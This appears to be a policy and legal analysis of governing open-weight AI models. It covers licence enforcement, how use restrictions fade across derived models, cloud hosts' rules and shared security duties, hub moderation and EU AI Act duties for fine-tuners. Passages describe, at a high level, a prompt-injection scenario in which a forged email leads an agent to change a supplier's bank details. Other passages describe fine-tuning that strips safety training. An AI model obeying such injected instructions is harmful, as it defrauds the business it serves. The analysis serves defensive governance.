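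Many models carry no use restrictions. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face and found licences for almost 650,000. Of these, 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences and 12.1% had licences that restrict behaviour, among which they count Llama's and Gemma's. DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model, then released R1 without any.

### Can a developer enforce a use restriction?

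A developer can base a restriction on copyright or on contract, and this choice determines whom it can sue. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, while copyright binds everyone. If copyright protects the weights, a person who copies them without meeting the licence's conditions infringes the developer's rights, even if that person never saw the licence.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that US copyright protects weights. Copyright requires a human author, and the US Copyright Office refuses to register material that a machine produces without a person's creative control. Developers choose the training data and the method, but the training process sets the billions of individual values. Copyright also excludes processes and methods of operation, and weights are essentially a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

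The best counterargument compares weights with compiled software. A compiled program is also a long string of numbers that people cannot read, yet copying it is infringement. People who download a model likewise copy all of its weights exactly. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any comparable sense.

A developer might instead claim rights in the collection of training data that shaped the weights. But developers seldom own that data, and collecting everything available online takes little creativity. The claim would also help authors and publishers who are suing AI companies to show that models contain copies of the works used to train them. Copyright probably protects the code that runs a model, but users can avoid that code by running the same weights with other software, such as vLLM.

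The position may differ in the EU, where the law gives a separate right to those who invest in building a database, whether or not the result is creative. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that this right could cover weights, including fine-tuned weights, because they are a collection of numbers that can be retrieved individually. The United States has no equivalent right, so a licence might bind someone who never agreed to it in the EU but not in the United States.

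Without copyright, the developer has to rely on contract. Meta asks people to accept its terms before they download Llama from the official source, and US courts would probably treat that acceptance as an agreement. But others regularly upload copies elsewhere, sometimes with the terms changed or missing. If the importer's IT contractor downloads one of these copies without accepting anything, Meta has no obvious contract with the contractor or the importer. It might have a claim against the uploader, if it could find them and prove a loss.

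A valid contract may still be unenforceable in the United States, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims that would create copyright-like rights Congress did not grant. Courts disagree about how far this goes. Since *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* in 1996, many have held that contract rights are different in kind from copyright and can be enforced. But in 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics site Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. In 2024 a California judge likewise rejected the social media company X's attempt to use its terms to stop another firm from collecting public posts.

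Henderson and Lemley expect terms that stop competitors from learning from a model to be the least enforceable under these rulings. They expect terms against harmful use to be more enforceable because they protect the public and do not mainly control copying. A clause on isolation or human approval, if a developer wrote one, would probably be among the more enforceable terms.

The model licence also gives few people a right to sue. A supplier who loses money through the importer's agent is not a party to the licence and would normally need some other legal ground. Klyman reports another criticism, that RAILs do not require licensees to enforce the restrictions against the people they pass the model to, while the developer cannot sue those people itself.

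Developers have reasons not to sue even when they can. Many trained their models on material from websites whose terms forbade it, so a ruling that made online terms easier to enforce could hurt them. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices over unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients contested the notices. By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce a responsible-use term. When people used open image models to make sexual images of others without consent, San Francisco's city attorney, rather than the models' developers, sued the websites involved under state law.

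Henderson and Lemley conclude that policymakers should define harmful uses in legislation rather than count on private terms. California's AI Transparency Act combines legislation with private terms. It requires certain developers to bind licensees by contract to keep a feature that labels AI-generated content. These developers must revoke the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has removed the feature. Revocation ends the licensee's permission to use the weights, but a downloaded copy still works.

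### Why companies may comply anyway

Licences can influence users even when enforcement is doubtful. Klyman expects private companies to comply with the policies of open-weight developers because breaking them carries legal risk. Even if a company's lawyers doubt that Meta would win a case, they have a reason to prefer another model if they think a dispute would cost more than switching. Klyman also notes that most users do not want to generate prohibited content, so a policy can guide them even if nobody enforces it.

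This argument is convincing for a bank or a software company with a legal department. It also fits with some developers' decisions to drop use restrictions to attract commercial users, whose lawyers might otherwise advise against the model. The effect is probably weaker for the importer, which may never read the licence. It is weaker still for the contractor who configures the agent, unless the importer's contract with them repeats the terms.

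Users have little information about how developers treat violations. According to the Stanford Center for Research on Foundation Models' *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. Most of those policies cover services on which a developer can suspend an account. For downloaded weights, McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for detecting violations as severely lacking. Code-scanning software can find a model inside a product, but it is hard to tell from a scan what the product's owner does with the model.

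The alleged use of Llama by the Chinese military is the best-known test of a licence against a user unlikely to fear a lawsuit. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, cite the allegation as evidence of an enforcement gap, since Meta's licence explicitly prohibited military use. If the allegation is true, Meta could have declared the use unauthorised or sued, but it would have little hope of making a foreign military obey a judgment. Özcan and colleagues conclude that technical access to the weights matters more than what the licence forbids.

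That conclusion holds for states and determined criminals. But a single alleged case involving an army is weak support for extending it to ordinary businesses, because an army is among the users least likely to change its plans over a licence. The importer has assets that a court can reach and a reputation with its suppliers. If it broke a restriction, the more likely reason is that nobody had told it about the restriction.

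### How far restrictions travel

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often restrictions remain visible as people modify models. In October 2025 they collected the records of all 2,142,823 public model repositories on Hugging Face. From the metadata, model cards and names, they identified 1,033,781 links between a model and one made from it. Each link counts as one derivation step, such as fine-tuning a model, merging it with another or compressing it.

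The researchers then used a set of rules to detect restrictions on harmful uses in each model's licence. They tested the rules against 200 licence texts that a person and an AI model had checked. Of the licences that the rules flagged, 96% did contain such restrictions, and the rules found 91% of the licences that contained them. The researchers started from 1,916 models that carried restrictions and had no parent model, and followed 133,812 descendants for up to ten steps.

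The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell by half every 1.31 steps. If *n* is the number of steps from the original model, the fitted curve is:

share still showing a restriction = 0.5^(*n* / 1.31)

The share of descendants that still show a restriction halves every 1.31 steps, so roughly 20% show one after three steps and roughly 2.5% after seven. This curve fits the overall data closely, and the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families all showed substantial losses.

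A model can easily be three steps removed from the original. For example, someone fine-tunes Llama to read invoices, someone else merges the result with a model that is better at Portuguese, and a third person compresses the merged model to run on an office computer. If the importer downloads the compressed version, its page has only about a one in five chance, on this curve, of still showing a restriction like Meta's.

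Some fine-tuners pass the terms on. The makers of Bode, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, adopted Meta's policy and replaced the name "Llama 2" with "Bode". But the *Bode Acceptable Use Policy* still directs readers to Meta's website for the latest version, so users can be unsure whose rules apply even when the terms are passed on.

Xu and colleagues also report that from the seventh step, at least 80% of descendants lack enough public evidence for anyone to judge which restrictions apply. This happens when a model has no usable licence information, when an ancestor has none, or when a merged model's parents have conflicting terms that the record does not resolve. The decay curve instead tracks models that still display a restriction.

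The two measures can therefore give different results for the same model. A Llama descendant with a clear MIT licence and well-documented ancestors no longer shows the restriction, but an auditor can still assess it, even if the auditor concludes that somebody removed terms that should have stayed. Another model may repeat Meta's policy in full but count as impossible to assess because one of its ancestors has no licence information.

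At the seventh step, an outsider could judge only 9% of models. The other 91% is well past the 80% threshold that Xu and colleagues chose to define the "governance horizon". The share that could be judged did not decline steadily. It was only 38% after the first step, rose above half at some points between the second and fourth, and was 26% at the sixth. The decay curve counts every pair of an original model and a descendant, while the other measure counts each descendant once, so one percentage cannot be subtracted from the other.

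The first-generation result may matter more in practice than the seventh-generation one, because most descendants are only a few steps from their original model. Since 62% of first-generation models lacked enough evidence, an operator can have trouble finding out which terms apply even to a model one generation removed from Llama.

Missing information explains much of the loss, but people also replace restrictive licences with permissive ones. Among merged models with at least one restricted parent, 6.6% had a permissive licence when the parents' terms conflicted, compared with 4.5% when all the parents had restrictions. The difference is small, and Xu and colleagues could not rule out that the models' age explained part of it.

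For comparison, they examined PyPI, the main library of Python packages. They started from packages under the GPL, a licence that requires derived software to stay open, and scored how restrictive the licences of dependent packages were. The average score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 within two steps along the dependency chain, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. Python packages list their dependencies in a form software can read, whereas a fine-tuned model's weights carry no such list. The comparison is loose because the GPL governs sharing, not harmful use, but it suggests that openness alone does not cause licence terms to be dropped.

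The study is limited to one platform at one time, and it measures public evidence rather than legal obligation. Meta's terms, for example, do not stop applying merely because a fine-tuner forgot to copy them. If copyright protects the weights, the importer could be bound by a restriction that it has no practical way to discover. Otherwise, it might be obeying a restriction that does not bind it.

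### Could Hugging Face fix the missing terms?

A model hub can require more information than fine-tuners now supply. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules that a platform such as Hugging Face might apply to models without usable licence information. Under the first, a model would inherit the strictest terms among its ancestors. Under the second, it would inherit terms only when its ancestors' terms matched. Under the third, every model covered by the rule would need a declared licence status, and a model with no ancestor whose terms were known would be treated as restricted by default.

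The first two rules produced nearly identical results. The table below gives the average number of steps before at least 80% of models became impossible to judge. Without any new rule, the average was seven steps.

| Share of undocumented models the platform covers | Inherit the strictest terms | Compulsory declaration |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 19.8 |
| 100% | More than 30 | More than 30 |

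Inheritance alone achieves almost nothing until the platform covers nearly every undocumented model, because many of these models have no ancestor with known terms to inherit. A single undocumented model also leaves its descendants uncertain, even those with clear licences of their own. Compulsory declaration works better because every model it covers then has known terms. At 75% coverage, results under both rules were unstable because they depended heavily on which models the simulated platform reached.

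The simulation measures whether a model has a licence label, not whether the label is correct. A default of "restricted" would mislabel some models whose makers wanted no restrictions, and a fine-tuner could complete a compulsory form by picking the first licence on the list. A platform would also need to check declarations across more than two million repositories. Hosting companies have their own rules for how customers may use models, but a hub's licence label has no effect on copies already downloaded.

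Xu and colleagues therefore recommend records that travel with the model, such as cryptographic signatures for each change, licence information embedded in the weights, or a registry that records which models derive from which without relying on each fine-tuner to remember. These methods are at an early stage, and nobody has shown that they would work across a whole platform or how much they would burden people who share models. They would also carry only the terms that developers had written, so from a reliable record of today's licences, the importer would learn that fraud is forbidden but not that it should keep its manager's approval switched on.

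## What do hosting providers control, and what do their policies require?

A company that runs a model for a customer, or rents out the machine it runs on, can stop doing so, while a developer that discovers a breach of its licence can usually do little more than sue. How much harm cutting off service prevents depends on what the company can see, which differs widely between managed inference, rented compute and model hubs.

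### What each kind of host can see and stop

Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* describes versions of all three in Foundry, its cloud service for AI models. In a "serverless" deployment, which is managed inference, Microsoft runs the model and the customer sends it prompts. Under "managed compute", which resembles rented compute, Foundry loads the weights onto dedicated virtual machines that the customer manages. A customer who downloads the weights from the catalogue chooses where to run them and is responsible for how the data is processed.

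Suppose the importer of kitchen equipment used managed inference. The host would receive the whole prompt, including the supplier's email, and its machines would produce the tool call with the new account number. Because the harness adds the tool's result to the next prompt, the host could usually read that the change had gone through. It could not see the accounting system itself, and it would not normally know whether a manager had approved the call.

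The host could block the reply containing the tool call. But it would first have to recognise the call as part of a fraud, and a request to update a supplier's bank details looks like ordinary bookkeeping. If the host suspended the account later, it would prevent the agent's next action but could not reverse the change to the bank details.

A hosting provider knows who pays for a machine and how much computing power and network traffic it uses, but the prompts, tool calls and logs stay inside the customer's system. The provider can still cut off the machine, along with everything else the customer runs on it. AWS (2026) commits in its general service terms to notifying a customer of prohibited content, and may disable access if the customer has not removed it within two business days. It can act without notice if the content is illegal or threatens its services. This procedure is better suited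 to phishing websites than to fraudulent payments, which may be complete within minutes.

A model hub sees who uploads a model and how often people download it. It can remove the files or restrict who may download them, but it has no connection to copies people already have. Some hubs also let visitors try a model on the hub's own machines, and the hub can see as much of that use as a managed inference provider could.

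### What the contracts forbid and require

AWS and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud companies, have rules for customers that apply on top of any model licence. Smaller inference companies set their own rules, which may be looser. The table compares AWS's Responsible AI Policy (2025) with Microsoft's Enterprise AI Services Code of Conduct (last revised in April 2025).

| | AWS | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
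| Forbidden uses | A short list, including deliberate deception, privacy violations and getting around safety filters | 21 restrictions on use, including manipulation, social scoring and impersonation, plus detailed content rules |
| Human oversight | For "consequential decisions", such as those about health, jobs or credit | For decisions that may seriously affect an individual, and for autonomous systems in general |
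| Other safeguards | Risk assessment and testing for consequential decisions | Continuous testing, access controls, detection of fraudulent users, and controls on what the application does |
| Checks on compliance | Customers must explain their intended uses if AWS asks | Microsoft asks customers to report suspected abuse |
| Loss of access | AWS may suspend customers who break its rules or do not answer its questions | Customers who break the code may lose access at Microsoft's sole discretion |

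The forbidden uses resemble those in model licences, but the human oversight rules go further. AWS's oversight requirement covers decisions that affect a person's fundamental rights, health or safety. It probably does not apply to the importer, because paying a supplier for saucepans does not obviously affect any of these. The importer could therefore stop requiring its manager's approval without clearly breaking the policy. If the agent then paid a thief, AWS would still hold the importer responsible, because the policy makes customers and their users responsible for all "actions taken" through its AI services.

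Microsoft's code requires customers who build systems that make decisions and act with little or no human intervention to have controls that warn of failures and help to correct them. Customers must also give people adequate means to monitor the system, detect anomalies and intervene, especially when an action is sensitive or irreversible and may cause harm. A change to a supplier's bank details fits that description well. The code does not demand approval before every such change, so the importer could instead alert its manager and delay the first payment to any new account. With neither approval nor a substitute, the importer would probably be in breach.

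This is a containment duty in the sense used here, and none of the main open-weight licences contains one. According to *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, the code applied only to Microsoft's own AI services and to models that Microsoft sold directly until June 2026. It now applies to every model that a customer deploys through Foundry, including open-weight models from other companies.

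The duty is hard to enforce. The code does not commit Microsoft to checking how customers configure their agents, and Microsoft cannot see an approval setting in the importer's harness, so it would probably learn that a control was missing only after something had gone wrong. A supplier who lost money could not rely on the code directly, because the promise is to Microsoft.

Hosting contracts can also restore rights that a developer loses when its model circulates freely. If the importer downloads an unofficial copy of Llama, it may have no contract with Meta. But Microsoft's terms for the Llama models it sells include extra conditions that Meta, as a named third party, has the right to enforce. Like Meta's own licence, these conditions include a promise to cover claims that others bring against Meta. Third-party models on Amazon's Bedrock may also come with the seller's own licence, according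 to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*.

Some developers use these contracts to require safeguards. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, requires Microsoft's customers to filter or review what its models produce, monitor their own users for abuse and cut off any user who breaks the rules. The Llama and Mistral terms on the same Microsoft page include no comparable requirements. SAMexpert points out that in June 2026 Microsoft moved all these conditions from its main contract to a documentation page, which it can change without listing the change in its monthly record of contract changes. An importer that wanted to comply would have to keep checking the page.

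### Do open-weight models get the same protection?

AWS and Microsoft do not apply the same filters, monitoring and legal protection to every model they offer, although a host could. Open weights are only part of the reason for the differences.

Whether Microsoft's filters apply depends on how the customer runs the model and who sells it. In the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft applies a default filter for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence to language models in serverless deployments. A customer can switch the filter off for an individual deployment. The filter also does not run if the customer calls the model through an interface other than the one Microsoft designed for it. Under managed compute, the customer must connect a filter and pay for it separately.

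Microsoft is stricter with the models it sells itself, which include some open-weight models such as Llama 4. Customers need Microsoft's approval to modify the filters or abuse monitoring for these models, and only certain customers can apply. Microsoft's staff may also analyse prompts and outputs for harmful content and signs of misuse. The importer could therefore be monitored more closely when using one open-weight model than when using another from the same catalogue.

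AWS distinguishes more clearly between open and closed models. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks that may apply to any model, including checks for images of child sexual abuse. When its classifiers flag traffic for most OpenAI models, AWS also keeps that traffic for up to 30 days for further automated analysis, but it exempts gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family. For Anthropic's closed models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS normally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag.

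A likely explanation is that developers of closed models can insist on monitoring. AWS's *Data retention* reports that some developers require Amazon to conduct human review as a condition of offering their models, and that AWS does not review customers' content for other models. A closed developer can withhold its model from a host that won't agree, but the developer of a permissively licensed model can't, because the host already has the weights. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, with its separate agreement for large hosts, could give an open-weight developer some of that bargaining power.

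Hosts have a reasonable case for monitoring open-weight models less. A determined abuser can run the same weights elsewhere, so storing everyone's prompts for a month reduces honest customers' privacy and may catch few criminals. This argument is stronger for misuse that depends on the model's knowledge, such as help with a weapon, than for accidents involving an agent. The importer's agent can change the same bank records whichever model it uses, and the importer doesn't want to avoid a host that might warn it of a problem.

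Developers also learn little about misuse from either company. AWS does not give them the traffic it retains, though its service terms allow it to share usage information that excludes customers' content. In serverless deployments, Microsoft may give a model's publisher the customer's contact details and the volume of use, but not the prompts or outputs. OpenAI could therefore find out from a host that gpt-oss was widely used without learning that agents built on it were obeying instructions hidden in emails.

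Legal protection tends to favour the host's own products. AWS promises to defend customers against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes intellectual property, and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. The promise covers only Amazon's own models and services. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to contracts, recorded an update in August 2026 that added two more Amazon services but no open-weight model from another company. Customers also lose the protection if they do not enable the available filters, or if the infringement would not have happened without their fine-tuning.

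Microsoft makes a similar promise for some of its products. Customers using Azure OpenAI or other services with adjustable safety systems qualify only if they apply every safeguard Microsoft requires, according to its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. SAMexpert reports that customers who connect an outside model to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lose the protection for that model's output unless it runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards. Developers sometimes offer protection themselves. Mistral, for example, promises to defend Foundry customers against claims that its models infringe intellectual property, except where somebody else's modification caused the claim.

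None of these promises would help the importer recover a stolen payment, because they cover claims over what a model writes, such as copyright infringement. The importer's loss comes from what its agent did with a valid key.

### How cloud companies divide responsibility for security

Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under a shared responsibility model. According to AWS's *Security in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS protects the infrastructure that runs its services (security "of" the cloud), and the customer protects what it builds on top (security "in" the cloud). The division depends on which service the customer buys, because a host is responsible for more when it runs more of the system.

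If the importer rented an ordinary machine from AWS and ran an open-weight model on it, it would have to maintain the serving software and the harness, set their permissions, keep the payment key safe and record what the agent did. AWS would have to keep other customers out of the machine. AWS's agent-hosting service also lets customers run agents on machines in their own account. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* says that this choice changes the division of responsibility, and that the agents run with whatever permissions the customer has assigned them.

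Customers can let an agent run as "root", the account with full control of a Linux machine, but AWS makes them responsible for what the agent does there. Running as root gives the agent no extra access to other machines or other customers' accounts. This limit protects AWS and its other customers, but it protects the importer much less, because the agent can still use a payment key stored on its machine to change records in an accounting system elsewhere.

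In the forged email case, then, AWS could meet all its duties and the importer would still lose the money. A good argument for this result is that only the importer knows which suppliers it has, how they normally announce a change of bank, and what its agent is supposed to do. AWS has no basis for deciding which account number is right.

The argument depends on customers understanding what they have taken on. A bank's security team will recognise "IAM access controls" on a list of customer duties and know how to handle it, but the importer's IT contractor may not realise that controlling the agent's most dangerous permission is entirely the contractor's job, even on a secure cloud service. The division of duties assigns tasks to customers without establishing whether they can perform them. A host could help those who can't by providing safer default settings.

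### When the host also runs the harness

Some hosts now sell a managed agent service, in which they also run the harness and supply isolation and permission controls. A self-hosting operator would have to build these parts of the environment. AWS's *Security and access controls* describes its version, the AgentCore harness, in detail.

Isolation is the clearest example. Each session runs in its own small virtual machine and shares no files or memory with other sessions. AWS maintains the boundary and patches the core of the operating system. The importer's invoice-matching scripts could run there without access to the office computers, and its contractor would not need to set up a sandbox.

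AWS also supplies a gateway that can check every tool call that passes through it. The customer writes rules about who may trigger which action, under what conditions and with what arguments. The importer could let anyone in the office ask the agent to read invoices, but let the agent change bank details only in a session the finance manager started.

These rules work outside the model. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* reports AWS's argument that restrictions enforced this way still hold after a prompt injection or a bug in the application. The argument is sound, because a forged email that makes the model request a change doesn't alter the rule that blocks it. However, the protection depends on what the rule allows. If the finance manager's own session processed the forged email, the call would come from an authorised person and the gateway would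 let it through. A rule that accepted only account numbers the firm had confirmed by telephone would be safer.

The customer is responsible for most of the remaining work. AWS writes that the harness "does not inspect the meaning of prompts, screen content, or enforce behavioral constraints", and it makes the customer responsible for preventing prompt injection. The customer must also decide who may use the agent, because anyone who passes the login check can reach all the tools the customer has configured. The harness refuses callers' requests to run a named tool directly, so tools run only when the model calls them. This stops a user from bypassing the model, but it does not protect against instructions in an email that lead the model to call a tool.

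A contractor who assumes that a managed service is safe by default could also overlook several other settings. Sessions run on the public network unless the customer connects them to a private one. AWS's sample permission policy lets the agent call every model available on Bedrock, although AWS advises customers to narrow it for serious use. The harness also treats any "skills" as trusted, and it can fetch these packages of instructions and scripts from outside sources. If an application passes on user input without checking it, a user could supply a malicious skill, or redirect the agent's requests and temporary credentials to a server they choose.

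AWS's payment service for agents shows that a host can have control without a duty to use it. AgentCore Payments connects agents to digital wallets that other companies provide, and ConductAtlas reports that it has moved from preview to general availability. Under the May 2026 terms, customers must test and monitor their use of the service, add safeguards such as human approval as appropriate, and be "solely responsible" for the transactions. AWS may limit the size, frequency or number of payments, but does not promise to. If the importer paid suppliers this way, AWS could limit the loss from a fraud, but the contract would make the importer responsible for preventing the fraud and bearing the loss.

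### How model hubs moderate

Model hubs began as libraries for researchers and had to decide how to handle uploaded models that other people found dangerous. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early case at Hugging Face.

In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of 4chan. He used the resulting model, GPT-4chan, to run a chatbot that posted there more than 30,000 times. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it on the site.

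Hugging Face had no content policy that covered the case. Three days after the upload, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let people try or deploy it easily. The staff later decided to block access completely. One user objected that "a model is a tool" and that other people might use it for legitimate work, such as research on detecting hate speech.

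Under Delangue's first offer, Hugging Face would have stopped running the model but left the weights available. Casual visitors would have found the model harder to use, but a programmer could still have downloaded it and built another chatbot. The complete block stopped new downloads from the site. Neither measure could affect Kilcher's own bot, which he eventually shut down himself.

Gorwa and Veale argue that models are harder to moderate than posts or videos because they are both content and tools. A model may reproduce illegal or copyrighted material from its training data, which a hub can treat much like an illegal image. But it may also be a general tool that becomes harmful only when someone connects it to other systems, and a hub cannot tell from the file whether that will happen. GitHub, a code-hosting site, faced a similar problem with hacking tools that security researchers also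 need. Gorwa and Veale found that hubs relied on a mix of licences, automated moderation and restricted access. At the start of 2024, they thought hubs lacked clear legal guidance.

For agents, hubs may help most by improving the instructions that accompany a model. Partnership on AI suggests that hubs review whether a model's documentation is complete and its advice on safe use adequate. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could ask the developer of a model meant for agents to explain which actions need approval and how to isolate the tools. Few developers now do this well, and hubs are among the few organizations that can ask most of them at once.

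Partnership on AI also acknowledges problems with reviewing models before upload. Developers often publish many small revisions, which review would slow down, and a hub that approves each model might look more like a publisher than a neutral platform. Reviewing every upload seems impractical on a hub as large as Hugging Face. Requiring review only for the most downloaded models would be more practical and would still reach many operators, though not those who use modified copies from obscure accounts.

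### Would it help to check who the customers are?

A host that knows who its customers are can refuse dangerous ones and help investigators find those who cause harm. AWS's service terms require customers to register with accurate information, but a customer's promise to do so does little to stop a criminal from using a false name.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud infrastructure companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report those who trained large AI models that could help with malicious hacking. The reporting requirement came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. The identity checks were based on a separate order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

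Even if it had taken effect, the proposal would have done little about agents built on released models. It covered services that let customers run software they choose, which describes rented machines much better than managed inference. The reports it required were about training, so a customer who rented a machine to run a downloaded model would not have triggered one. The identity record could still have helped the police trace someone who used a rented machine for fraud.

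Identity checks also address only malicious operators. The importer would pass any check because it is a legitimate business with a real address. The thief who forged the supplier's email would never be checked, because the thief used the importer's agent and was not a cloud customer. For careless operators, a host's rules about permissions and oversight matter more than whether it knows who they are.

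The main objection to strict rules for hosts is that customers can leave. A host's ban doesn't cut someone off from an open-weight model the way a developer's ban cuts them off from a closed one, because they can run the open-weight model elsewhere. Someone banned by one host of Kimi K3, for example, could turn to several others. Strict rules in one country could also send business to hosts in another without reducing misuse.

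The effect of hosts' rules depends partly on the size of the model. Few companies can serve the largest models cheaply, so a rule that bound all the major hosts would leave an abuser with slower or more expensive options. An abuser doesn't need a host for a model that fits on a personal computer. Customers can also avoid some controls without changing companies. For example, a Foundry customer who moves a model from a serverless deployment to managed compute is no longer subject to the default filter, though Microsoft's code of conduct still applies.

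The importer has little reason to move to another host just to avoid asking a manager to approve a few changes of bank details each year, because moving is far more work. It is more likely to move because another provider is cheaper, and to lose a filter or an oversight requirement it never knew it had.

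## When does a fine-tuner take over the developer's duties?

Many operators run models that someone other than the developer has changed. The developer's safety tests cover the original model, so someone needs to check how the changed version behaves. EU law can pass some of the developer's duties to a fine-tuner, but only if the change used a very large amount of computing power, and few changes do.

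### What fine-tuners do to a model

The most familiar change is further training. The fine-tuner supplies examples of the output it wants, and software adjusts the weights to make similar output more likely. Suppose a bookkeeping software company trains an open-weight model on old invoices and supplier emails, and the importer of kitchen equipment uses the result in its agent. The software company wants the model to read invoices better and doesn't intend to change anything else.

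Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them, and needs no new training. Compression reduces the memory or computation needed to run a model. Quantisation, a common method, stores each weight less precisely. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 at four bits. Some fine-tuners also edit the weights directly to stop the model from refusing requests. They usually intend to weaken a safeguard, while people who merge or compress a model may weaken one by accident.

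Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safety training because the same weights affect both its safety and its other abilities. For example, the weights that help it read an invoice also help determine whether it refuses a request or obeys an order hidden in an email, so training it to read invoices better can change those behaviors too.

In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. As *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) recounts, they needed only ten examples when they designed them to do damage, and the fine-tuning cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. The attack worked on Meta's Llama 2 and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, so the weakness is not limited to open weights. The developer of a closed model can at least check the training data that customers send it, while the developer of a downloaded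 model never sees that data.

Those models are now old, but more recent assessments support the same conclusion. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues still listed unintended damage from harmless fine-tuning among the accident risks of open-weight models. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and conclude that defences can only make this harder.

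The importer more urgently needs to know whether its agent still ignores instructions in a forged email. Meta's figure for Muse Glimmer, a 28.4% success rate for such attacks, applies to the weights Meta released. If the bookkeeping company trained that model on invoices, the rate could rise because the training disturbed what Meta had taught the model, or fall if the company included forged emails and the right responses to them. The company would have to repeat the test to find out.

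Fine-tuning also makes later fixes harder to deliver. If Meta published a corrected Muse Glimmer, the bookkeeping company would have to repeat its fine-tuning on the new version before the importer could install the result. Meanwhile, as Tse and colleagues point out, a flaw in a popular model can persist in many products at once.

### What the EU asks of a model's provider

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. This is normally the organisation that develops the model and first makes it available on the EU market under its own name, even if it charges nothing and is based outside the EU. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations (individual calculations) and it can generate language, or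 images or video from text. If a developer uploads such a model to a hub, the provider is the developer rather than the hub.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out the basic duties. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give documentation to companies that build the model into their own systems;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
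- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if it is based outside it.

The documentation for other companies comes closest to addressing the execution environment, because it must cover infrastructure, necessary tools and instructions for use. The Commission does not specifically ask for advice on approvals or isolation.

Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from everything on the list except the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the model poses systemic risk. In return, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The European Commission expects that information to cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of building it into a system, including a suitable configuration "where applicable". Even a model card with as little information about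 permissions as Z.AI's for GLM-5.3 might well satisfy this.

A model needs more than public weights to qualify for the exemption. The Commission excludes models whose licences restrict use above a certain scale or require a separate commercial licence for specific uses, so Moonshot's hosting condition would probably disqualify Kimi K3. The Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights.

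Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, whether or not their weights are open. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, although its provider can contest this. The provider must notify the Commission, test the model (including with simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

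All these duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also order a provider to recall a model from the market, though downloaded copies would remain. Three weeks after these powers took effect, the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

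The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act, the "Digital Omnibus", seems to have left these duties unchanged. It mainly postpones rules for high-risk AI systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no change to model providers' duties, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, finds that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force. However, the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extends the AI Office's supervision to AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the model's provider.

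### The one-third rule

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. The European Commission considers them the provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. To make this easier to check, the Commission uses computing power as an indicator. It treats a fine-tuner as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

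Developers do not always publish how much computing power they used. A fine-tuner who cannot be expected to know the figure, and cannot estimate it, uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22.

Even a fine-tuner that crosses the threshold takes over only part of the developer's duties. Its documentation needs to describe only the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. The original developer remains responsible for documenting the original model.

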